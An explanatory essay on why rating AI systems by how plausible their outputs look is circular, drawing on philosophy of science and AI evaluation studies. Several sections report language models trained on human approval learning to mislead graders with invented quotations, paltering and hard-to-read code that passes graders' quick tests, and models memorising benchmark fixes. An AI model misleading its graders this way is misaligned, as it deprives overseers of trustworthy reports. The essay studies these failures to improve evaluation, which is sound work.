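# Verifying the reliability of AI systems without relying on how plausible their outputs look

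## Why is it circular to rate an AI system's reliability by how plausible its outputs look?

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do and how often it gets things right. Developers evaluate a system before releasing it, and careful buyers do so before buying it. Much of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text on almost any subject that is just as fluent when it is false.

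A system's *reliability* is the share of its outputs that are correct over a stated set of tasks. A tax assistant that gets 820 of 1,000 questions right is 82% reliable on those questions, and it may do much better or worse on others. Correct here means matching the *ground truth*, which is whatever is in fact right for a task, whether or not anyone knows it. Evaluators seldom have direct access to ground truth, so they use an *answer key*, a set of recorded answers that they treat as correct but that can contain mistakes.

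A *grader*, which may be a person or a program, must decide whether each output is correct. Some graders have a very good way to check. For example, a program can multiply two numbers and compare its result with the system's. Many others have only their own sense of the subject, so they decide whether the output looks right to them. This is a *plausibility judgement*, and it becomes a problem when an evaluator adds up a few hundred of them and reports the total as the system's reliability.

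### Where people's verdicts come in

The most public method is the preference vote, in which a website visitor sees two answers from unnamed systems and picks the one they prefer. The site then ranks the systems using many thousands of these votes. In medicine or law, an evaluator may instead pay experts to read a system's answers and mark them. Marking from scratch is slow, so experts also write rubrics, which are lists of points a good answer should contain, and someone else can check the answers against them.

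The grader is now often an *AI judge*, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. AI judges are usually trusted because their verdicts match those of human raters most of the time, and developers tune them to increase that agreement. A score produced by software may therefore still depend indirectly on people's sense of what looks right.

Human verdicts still have value. A chemist who sees that a proposed synthesis would explode is using real knowledge of chemistry. But the evaluator needs to know whether the chemist's verdicts are correct on the tasks at hand, and what evidence would have come to light if they weren't.

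### The circle

The simplest version involves one system and one grader.

1. The grader accepts an output when it fits what the grader expects a correct answer to look like.
2. The evaluator counts accepted outputs as correct.
3. So the reliability figure is the share of outputs that fit the grader's expectations.
4. That share equals the system's reliability only if the grader's expectations match ground truth on these very tasks.

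Steps 1 to 3 describe an ordinary evaluation. Step 4 is the one that needs evidence, but it usually rests on the grader's verdicts seeming sensible to the grader, or to an evaluator with the same beliefs about the subject. If a whole profession believes something false about a drug, its graders will pass a system that repeats the mistake and fail one that corrects it.

Checking a grader by adding more graders and measuring how far they agree does not show that the graders are competent or that the outputs they accept are correct. Competent graders agree, but graders may agree either because they all see the facts or because they all learned from the same textbook, and the agreement looks identical in both cases. Mistakes that several graders make on the same items are called *shared errors*, and graders who share all their errors agree perfectly.

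*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models judge whether an AI system complies with the European Union's AI Act. For comparison, the team recruited six people with legal training and had three of them score each of 120 excerpts of technical documentation, from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The team calls this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions. One excerpt about credit scoring, for example, received a 1, a 5 and a 5. Two of the annotators tended to score in opposite directions, and excluding them would have raised the figure to 0.786, but the team kept them in to avoid selecting its data after the fact.

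The disagreement in that last case shows that at least one of the three lawyers badly misjudged the system. If the dissenter had also written 5, alpha would have been higher, but the excerpt might still have described an unlawful system. Agreement among panel members is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that some of them are wrong.

Rating an AI system by plausibility becomes more circular when the grader's expectations come partly from the system. Someone who consults a chatbot every day can pick up its facts and phrasing, then use them to grade new outputs. Training can also make the rating more circular. Developers commonly have raters compare outputs, train a second model to predict which outputs raters will like, and then adjust the system until its outputs score well with that model. This improves the system where raters can tell right from wrong, but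 where they can't, a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a correct one and may be much easier to produce.

If a system was trained to increase raters' approval, an evaluator who then scores it by the approval of similar raters is measuring the same quantity that the training raised. The score would have gone up whether the outputs had become more accurate or only better presented.

### What an approval rate leaves open

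A little arithmetic shows how bad this can get. The *approval rate* is the share of outputs that graders accept as correct. Two things can happen when a grader accepts an output, because the output may be correct or it may be wrong. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. If r is the system's reliability, a fraction r of the outputs is correct and a fraction 1 − r is wrong, so

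approval = r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR.

Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 outputs, and graders accept 95% of the correct outputs from both. The first system is right 82% of the time, and its mistakes are easy to see, so graders accept only 10% of them. The second is right half the time, but its mistakes are convincing, and graders accept 65% of them. Graders would therefore accept about 800 outputs from each system.

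| | Plain system | Convincing system |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 82% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 65% |
| Correct outputs accepted | 779 | 475 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 18 | 325 |
| Approval rate | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 2.3% | 40.6% |

The convincing system has a slightly higher approval rate even though it is much worse, so the approval rates don't reveal how often a user would encounter errors. Among the outputs the graders would accept, about 1 in 44 from the plain system is wrong, compared with 2 in 5 from the convincing one.

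These numbers are invented, and actual false positive rates would have to be measured. But it is risky to treat the false positive rate in the equation as a fixed trait of the grader, because it depends just as much on what the wrong outputs look like. The same careful lawyer may catch nine in ten of one system's mistakes and only a third of another's. Suppose the convincing system began with the plain system's false positive rate of 10%, which would have given it an approval rate of 52.5%. Training that raised the false positive rate to 65% without teaching the system any new facts would have raised approval to 80%, which would look like rapid progress on a chart.

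In the extreme case, graders accept wrong outputs as often as correct ones, so TPR equals FPR and r drops out of the equation. The approval rate is then the same for a system that is always right and one that is never right.

The evaluator can solve the equation for r only if both rates are known. Measuring those rates requires knowing which outputs are actually correct, at least for some sample, and that returns the evaluator to step 4.

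### A quarrel over gravitational waves

Physicists ran into this circularity with an instrument as the grader. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, describes the case in *Changing Order* (1985), which Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* summarises with long quotations. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed to have detected gravitational waves, the faint disturbances that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar, hung from a wire in a vacuum and insulated from vibration by a stack of lead and rubber. A passing wave would set the bar ringing, and crystals would turn the ringing into an electrical signal. Weber reported about seven peaks a day, far too many for the cosmology of the time, which implied that a universe radiating so heavily would soon burn itself up.

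Six other experiments looked for the waves and found none. Their results are less decisive than they sound, because Weber found fault with all six and his critics found fault with five.

Collins used this case to describe what he called the *experimenter's regress*. Whether a detector ought to register anything depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. To find out, physicists must build a good detector. But to know that a detector is good, they must see it give the correct result, which is what they were trying to find out. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, summarizes the problem by saying that a correct outcome is one that comes from good apparatus, and good apparatus is apparatus that gives the correct outcome. The circle described in the previous pages has the same form, with "output" in place of "outcome" and "grader" in place of "apparatus".

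Collins interviewed physicists about how they decided whom to believe. Their reasons included the experimenter's reputation for running a big laboratory, the prestige of the university, nationality, and the style and presentation of the results. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could have settled the matter, and that the community closed the debate by other means. Feiten objects that scientists may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones are available. The physicists' reasons are still a concern for anyone who relies on expert graders, because "style and presentation" is close to a definition of plausibility.

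Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, thought Collins had overlooked the obvious solution, which is to calibrate the instrument by feeding it a signal whose correct reading is already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin wrote with Slobodan Perovic, gives the example of a new spectrometer. Before trusting it on an unknown substance, a physicist checks that it reproduces the Balmer series, the known pattern of lines in hydrogen's spectrum. If it can't, there is good reason to doubt everything else it shows.

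Weber's critics did the equivalent by putting pulses of known energy into their bars. They could detect the pulses, but Weber's method of analysis could not pick such pulses out. (Collins calls the pulses electrostatic and Franklin calls them acoustic.) Weber had suggested that real waves came in longer pulses, which his procedure was better at catching. The critics therefore ran his procedure on their data and still found nothing. They also exchanged data and programs to check one another.

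A programming error in Weber's work produced false coincidences between his two detectors. More seriously, he reported coincidences between two detectors whose data had been taken four hours apart. A real wave would cross both detectors at practically the same moment, so a procedure that finds matches in recordings from different hours would find matches anywhere.

Collins had already made the good point that calibrating an instrument assumes the known signal acts on it in nearly the same way as the unknown signal will. This assumption is normally too obvious to mention, but in a dispute about a new phenomenon it may be what the two sides disagree about. One researcher objected that a pulse applied to one end of a bar is not equivalent to a gravitational wave acting on the whole bar, and tried a small rotating bar as the source instead. Collins adds that Weber could have held out longer by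 rejecting electrostatic calibration, and that he could have rejected the rotating masses too, since they produce the gravitational pull of a nearby moving object rather than a gravitational wave. He also denies ever claiming that the critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible.

Franklin has the stronger case about the episode itself. The cross-checks were numerous and of different kinds, and the four-hour coincidences would be damning under almost any theory of gravitational waves. But Collins has a point about the logic that Franklin's evidence does not remove. Calibration replaces one large judgement ("this detector works") with a smaller one ("this test signal resembles the real thing"), which somebody still has to make. This is an improvement because the smaller judgement is more specific and other people can test it, as the researcher with the rotating bar tried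 to do.

The objection matters more in some cases than in others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, the gravitational-wave experiments were atypical, and in most experiments the test signal is clearly adequate. Collins's book also describes a case where the regress did not arise. A physicist had great trouble building a new type of laser, but nobody disputed whether a given laser worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete.

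Some outputs of AI systems can be checked directly, like the laser. A program meant to sort a list, for example, either sorts it or doesn't. Other outputs are closer to the gravitational waves, such as a forecast that comes due in ten years. Collins's objection applies in its original form when an evaluator tests graders by planting known mistakes among the items, because graders who catch the planted mistakes may still miss the ones the system makes.

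### Goldfinches and petrol gauges

Philosophers of knowledge have studied the general logic of this problem. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The natural way is to collect a track record. If somebody believes, from looking, that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, Alston checks the belief by looking too. Sending a second person "hardly changes the logic of the situation", and if he set up a camera, someone would still have to look at the photographs.

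If the record shows that 97% of the beliefs were true, one can argue from it that perception is reliable. This argument does not use its conclusion as a premise, so it is not circular in the crude sense, but anyone who accepts its premises is already relying on perception in practice. Alston called this *epistemic circularity*, where the support for a source of belief consists of things one believes because of that source. His remark about the second observer applies unchanged to panels of graders.

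Alston then argued, in apparent support of the other side, that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. If seeming to see a tree, with no strong reason for doubt, is enough to justify believing the tree is there, then one doesn't first need to justify that belief by showing that eyes are reliable, and a long record of such beliefs may legitimately support the claim that eyes are reliable. According to *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016), he remained divided over the following decades, because he also thought that beliefs about our basic sources of belief lacked a desirable standing that circular arguments could not give them, and that perhaps nothing could.

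A plausibility panel would be difficult to defend on Alston's terms. He granted that a circular argument cannot rationally persuade a person who truly doubts the source, and an evaluation of an AI system exists largely for people who don't yet trust it. He was also writing about what he called *basic* sources, those for which every otherwise good argument has to draw on the source itself. Perception is plausibly a basic source, but a grader's feeling that a piece of code looks right is not, because anyone can check it by running the code.

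His discussion does set a sensible limit on what to demand of a check. Even after the code has run, a person still reads the result off a screen. Every check relies on human faculties to some extent, so an evaluator who refused to rely on them could not check anything. It is enough that the check does not depend on the judgement in dispute, which is whether the output looks right.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, retells an example that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave in 2000. Roxanne has never found out whether her car's petrol gauge works. When it reads "F", she concludes that the tank is full, then notes that the gauge and the tank matched on this occasion. She does this day after day, with different readings, and infers from her perfect record of matches that the gauge is reliable.

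This reasoning is plainly faulty, and it is called *bootstrapping*. The example was aimed at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge is reliable, then on that theory each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank is justified, and so, it seems, is her conclusion. Titelbaum reports that Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before one has grounds to think the source reliable. Requiring those grounds first is not an easy solution. Cohen's *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010) begins from the worry that this requirement seems natural but may leave no perceptual belief justified.

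An evaluator need not settle any of this to see what Roxanne should have done. She should have used a dipstick.

### The test

People tend to say that a dipstick is a better check than another look at the gauge because it is "independent", but Titelbaum complains, fairly, that there is little in the literature on what the word means here. His own diagnosis starts from an old idea: "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either." Roxanne could have known on the first morning how her investigation would end, because she would record a match whatever the gauge read. If the gauge was good, she would finish with a justified belief that it was reliable (on the theory under attack), and if it was bad, she would find no evidence against it. Titelbaum calls this a *no-lose investigation* and argues that no correct theory of justification allows one.

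He illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is really a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening telling stories of his conquests, which must be true if he is a ladies' man and convincingly invented if he isn't. The jester's stories are wonderful and all true, but the king learns nothing from them, because he would have heard equally good stories either way. Training an AI system on raters' approval can have much the same effect. The system learns to give correct answers when those are what raters accept, and convincing answers when it can't produce correct ones.

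Titelbaum notes that a test is not flawed merely because its result was bound to be favourable. Someone who drills for oil where there is oil will find it, but nothing is wrong with the drilling, because the driller did not know beforehand that a dry hole was impossible. Similarly, a reliable system may pass every check that anyone runs on it without casting doubt on the checks.

This gives a test for any evaluation procedure: could it have returned a bad verdict if the system were unreliable?

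The test needs some care with panels of graders, because they do reject some outputs. In the worked example, the graders rejected 175 of the convincing system's 500 mistakes. So a plausibility panel is not strictly a no-lose investigation, and it will catch an unreliable system whose mistakes look like mistakes. It will miss the mistakes that look right, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to find, since users will not notice them either. An *independent check* is therefore a check that could go against the system even if every grader found its output convincing. Checking the dipstick qualifies, and so does running a program on inputs with known results, as long as those results did not come from the system. Reading the gauge a second time does not qualify, and neither does having a passenger read it and agree.

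Passing the test is only a minimum, because a check that fails a bad system once in a thousand tries would meet it and still be of little use. When an output passes a check, the odds that it is correct are multiplied by TPR/FPR, the share of correct outputs that pass divided by the share of wrong outputs that pass. This ratio is 95/10, or 9.5, for the plain system and 95/65, or about 1.5, for the convincing one. If an output from the convincing system starts at even odds, a pass raises its chance of being correct to 59%. A check that let through 95% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones would raise it to 99%.

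### When plausibility is the thing to measure

A plausibility rating is a direct measurement, and so not circular, when the evaluator wants to know how realistic something looks. Marino and colleagues used one this way for the compliance benchmark. They had a language model write the 120 excerpts of technical documentation about fictional AI systems, because companies keep their real documentation confidential and paying experts to write new documents costs too much. They then asked their legal experts to rate how plausible each excerpt was, meaning whether it was realistic, logically consistent, and like a document a large European company might give its compliance assessor. The median rating was 4 out of 5.

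The excerpts describe systems that do not exist, so they cannot get facts about those systems wrong. If an excerpt seems right to a specialist, it has more or less the realism the team wanted. A small gap remains, because "realistic" also implies a likeness to real documents, and a lawyer who has seen few of those can only compare the excerpt with what they expect one to look like. One way to close the gap would be to mix genuine documents with the synthetic ones and test whether the experts can tell them apart.

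Ten language models also scored the excerpts in this dataset for compliance, and Marino and colleagues compared each model's scores with the median expert's. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. At the other end, o3 mini scored above the median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on 1.7%. The team accurately describes these results as closeness to expert judgement. A compliance officer who concluded that Gemini is right about the law 94% of the time would be assuming that the median expert was right, and no model's score on this benchmark could show that assumption to be false.

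## How far do plausibility and correctness come apart in practice?

The worked example comparing the plain and convincing systems used invented false positive rates of 10% and 65%. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured actual rates in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to win human approval, then asked people to grade outputs from before and after the training, using tasks for which the experimenters knew the correct answers.

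They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common training method described earlier, in which a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict what raters will like.

### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. Three to five people who read without a time limit had determined the right answer. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic puzzles with about 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its puzzle.

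For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public preference-voting site, and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them. But in a pilot study, people checking a program wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This crude proxy correlated with graders' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the graders' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), while actual correctness correlated with graders' verdicts at only 0.49.

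Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, graded the reading task, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering graded the programs. Each task had 250 questions. Graders had 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program, and those grading programs could run the code on their own inputs. Graders earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were reading. The team had hired ten more freelancers and ten more students, but dropped them after a trial round for faults such as agreeing blindly with the model or submitting verdicts that read like ChatGPT's.

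After training, approval rose in all three set-ups while correctness barely moved.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Graders' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

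Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the trained model's mistakes were not harder to spot merely because of which questions it got wrong. The graders' 58.5% error rate is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

These rates also limit how strongly an acceptance suggests that an output is correct. Suppose that the students accepted every correct program, which is the best case, and that the measured rates hold for all wrong programs. If a program initially has a 50% chance of being correct, their acceptance would raise that chance to 77% before the training and 68% after it. For the reading task with task-specific rewards, the same calculation gives 71% and 61%.

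The graders worked at least as hard on the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of graders, depending on the set-up, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

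### How the wrong answers got through

Wen and colleagues used the graders' explanations of their verdicts to work out what had changed. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. The earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer, and one of its arguments began by supporting answer A and ended by supporting B. The trained model argued consistently for one answer, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In an argument about academic publishing, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a grader agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer, which is harder to catch because a grader who looks up the quotation will find it.

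Wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first test a grader wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the grader's tests. In one pair, graders recognized that the earlier model's program was wrong, though it passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the errors in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so graders gave up on reading it and relied on their own few tests. It also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

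Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, rewarding right answers or programs that passed every test, and had people grade the outputs for a subset of 160 questions. The models became more accurate, but the graders' approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading-comprehension model's explanations had not improved with its answers, so graders often said they were unsure. An evaluator who relied on approval would have missed the only kind of training that improved accuracy.

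### The missing stories

No one has shown a flaw in the measurements of graders, but the training behind them has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on the experiment and found that the code had cut each story the reading model saw to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer in 86–88% of examples. That figure depends on an AI judge, but the first tenth of a story probably does often leave out the answer. The reward models saw none of the story and scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself.

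In that position, a model can't learn to give correct answers, and a reward model can't reward it for them. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics then fixed the version of the set-up that used Chatbot Arena votes. They switched to a newer model that could take in a whole story, gave the full text to both the model and the reward model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had stalled or fallen as the reward went up. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. One of the other changes, perhaps the newer model or the reasoning before answering, therefore also had an effect, but the critics did not test which.

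Wen's team told the critics that the restriction was deliberate, because real graders don't have time to check long documents either. The paper weakens this defence by presenting the training as standard practice without mentioning the restriction. The critics are right on that point, and the 24-point rise in false positives doesn't show what ordinary RLHF does to a model.

But the critics' evidence is partial. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human grading, so we don't know how convincing people would find the repaired model's remaining mistakes. They found milder faults in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that graders couldn't read. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that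 misleading behaviour has already appeared in products tuned on their users' reactions.

The two results are fairly consistent, since approval training should make a system more accurate only where approval depends on the facts. Developers train systems on many questions that raters can't check in the time they have, so the crippled experiment may describe that part of training better than its critics allow. Neither team measured how much of training involves such questions.

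*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase from the baseline. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the same training increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to give a false impression). These results show that satisfaction rose along with language that makes inaccuracy harder to notice, but they don't show that the responses became less accurate, since an unverified claim can still be true.

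### Hurried graders and small models

One objection is that Wen and colleagues gave their graders an impossible task, since nobody can read 3,700 words carefully in three minutes. The graders were freelancers who read competently but had no special knowledge of the passages, and the models had only about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the graders' ability, and suggest studying how it affects the results.

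The time limit affects the size of the numbers, since a reader with an hour would catch many of the invented quotations by searching the passage for them. But the limit is more realistic than it looks. According to Wen and colleagues, people who vote on public comparison sites often spend about a minute, and users in a hurry may spend less. More expertise and time don't eliminate the problem. In one test, specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the testers knew, and some mathematical proofs have convinced their readers and later turned out to be wrong.

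The age of the models is harder to allow for, because a newer model's false positive rate could be higher or lower. A current system would get far more of these questions right, but its remaining mistakes would be on harder questions, and its arguments for those wrong answers would be better written. The false positive rate could therefore rise even as reliability improves, so evaluators have to measure it on each new system rather than infer it from reliability.

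### What graders respond to

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They found that assertiveness distorted people's marking of errors, and that people preferred the more assertive outputs. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to false statements and inconsistency. Because the researchers varied the wording deliberately, their result is good evidence that wording itself influences the marks.

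A later and much smaller study, *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), examined what happens when people try to rate several qualities separately. Three evaluators graded answers from four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat) in three rounds of 10, 7 and 6 questions. In the first two rounds they scored a long list of criteria on a five-point scale, and in the third they just reported errors. Two analysts graded the same answers and then studied the evaluators' scores and comments.

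Evaluators mixed up the criteria. When they were supposed to be scoring correctness, they commented on an answer's depth, bias or consistency. They treated groundedness (whether sources support an answer) as depth, and judged understanding by how natural the text sounded. They also gave credit for long answers and long lists of references, sometimes when the references were broken or irrelevant. Gemini answered a question about bus passengers' rights in 1,551 words and Le Chat answered it in 386, but the analysts did not find quality proportional to length.

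The third round contained questions about things that don't exist. One was about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Le Chat confidently described the charter's adoption in May 2025. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. The evaluators were university researchers who study generative AI and knew they were looking for errors, but none of them reported the contradiction.

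This study is not a sound basis for a percentage. All six project members co-wrote the paper and came from one institution, and both evaluators and analysts complained of an overwhelming workload, which could have caused some of the lapses. The analysts decided what counted as a missed error or a confused criterion, and nobody outside the team checked their decisions. An analyst might have treated a comment about depth as a misunderstanding of correctness when the evaluator simply considered an incomplete answer incorrect. Oliveira and colleagues also didn't vary length or fluency while holding the facts constant, so they can't show that either one caused the high marks. Their cases do show that separate boxes for correctness and style don't guarantee separate judgements, so a longer marking form may not solve the problem.

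### Feeling faster

People can also misjudge how much an AI system helps them, even on their own work. This is a different question from reliability, since a tool that is often wrong may still save time, but it can be answered by timing the work.

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

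Before the tasks, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The trial still relied on the programmers' own reports, but it used the times they recorded for each task instead of one overall impression, and it fairly compared work done with and without AI. No programmer could have made that comparison alone, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

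The slowdown was specific to those tools and those people, who knew their projects very well. In February, METR (2026) published a follow-up with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Many developers now refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made these problems worse.

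So AI may well have started to save these programmers time, but their confidence in it has made the saving harder to measure. Asking them how much time they save is no substitute for measuring it. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that people's median estimate of their speed-up from AI was three times. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of the value AI added to their work than any other group, and METR suspects they had the earlier trial in mind. The survey relies on the sort of estimate that was off by 39 percentage points in 2025, and its results don't show whether people have become better at estimating.

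The gap between plausibility and correctness was already large before Wen and colleagues did any approval training, when their graders accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs. The gap depends on the system as well as the grader, since the same pool of people did much worse on the trained models' mistakes. It can also grow when a model is trained for approval, at least where the source of approval doesn't have access to the facts. A grader's record on last year's model is therefore poor evidence of how well they will judge this year's, particularly if the developer trained for grader approval in between.

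## Which checks need no human verdict on the output?

Evaluators can avoid being misled by convincing mistakes if they use checks that don't require anyone to judge whether an output looks right. The four main checks are running the code, having a program check the proof, waiting for the predicted event, and measuring what people achieve with the system's help. Good prose doesn't count toward success in any of them. But people still have to decide what counts as success, and this decision, the *specification*, can also be wrong.

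### Running the code

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, dates from 2023 and uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the scoring works.

1. The benchmark's builders take an issue (a bug report or a request for a feature) that a project's developers have already resolved.
2. They keep the tests that came with the developers' solution. Some of these fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Others pass on both, and so show whether a change has broken something that used to work.
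3. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests.
4. A program applies the system's changes and runs the tests. The system has solved the problem only if all of them pass.

Running a program is an independent check on whether it works. Nobody reads the code, so it makes no difference how professional it looks, and a wrong program can fail even if every programmer who saw it would have approved it.

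The tests are still a grader, though, with a true positive rate and a false positive rate. They reject correct programs if they are too strict and accept wrong ones if they are too weak. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the bad problems by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the problems.

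OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a detail that the issue didn't ask for. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if it has no function of that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the problem description. In one case, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

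The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified. It examined only problems that a strong model kept failing, not the other 362, so it does not show that most of the benchmark is broken. It was also likely to miss problems whose tests are too weak, because models tend to pass them.

The audit also found evidence that some of the problems were in the models' training data, so a pass on those problems may reflect memorization. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's release notes. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

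OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

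The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3 must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-based review did so in only 4.1%, so the two groups disagree about which tests are too weak.

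OpenAI has an interest in reporting tests that are too strict, because it sells some of the models that these benchmarks score and such tests make them look worse. But it also reported faults that make its models look better, and anyone can look up the missing function name.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

Programmers expect more of a code change than passing the tests. In an open-source project, a maintainer reviews each proposed change, called a *pull request*, and decides whether to merge it into the main code. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

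METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI system's acceptance rate by 68%, so a system with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the systems still scored about 24 points higher on the automatic tests than in the maintainers' reviews.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a real error. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer has good reason to reject those, but they aren't wrong in the way a program with a bug is. The test results and the maintainers' decisions differ partly because the maintainers applied a different specification, which included whether they wanted the change as well as whether it worked.

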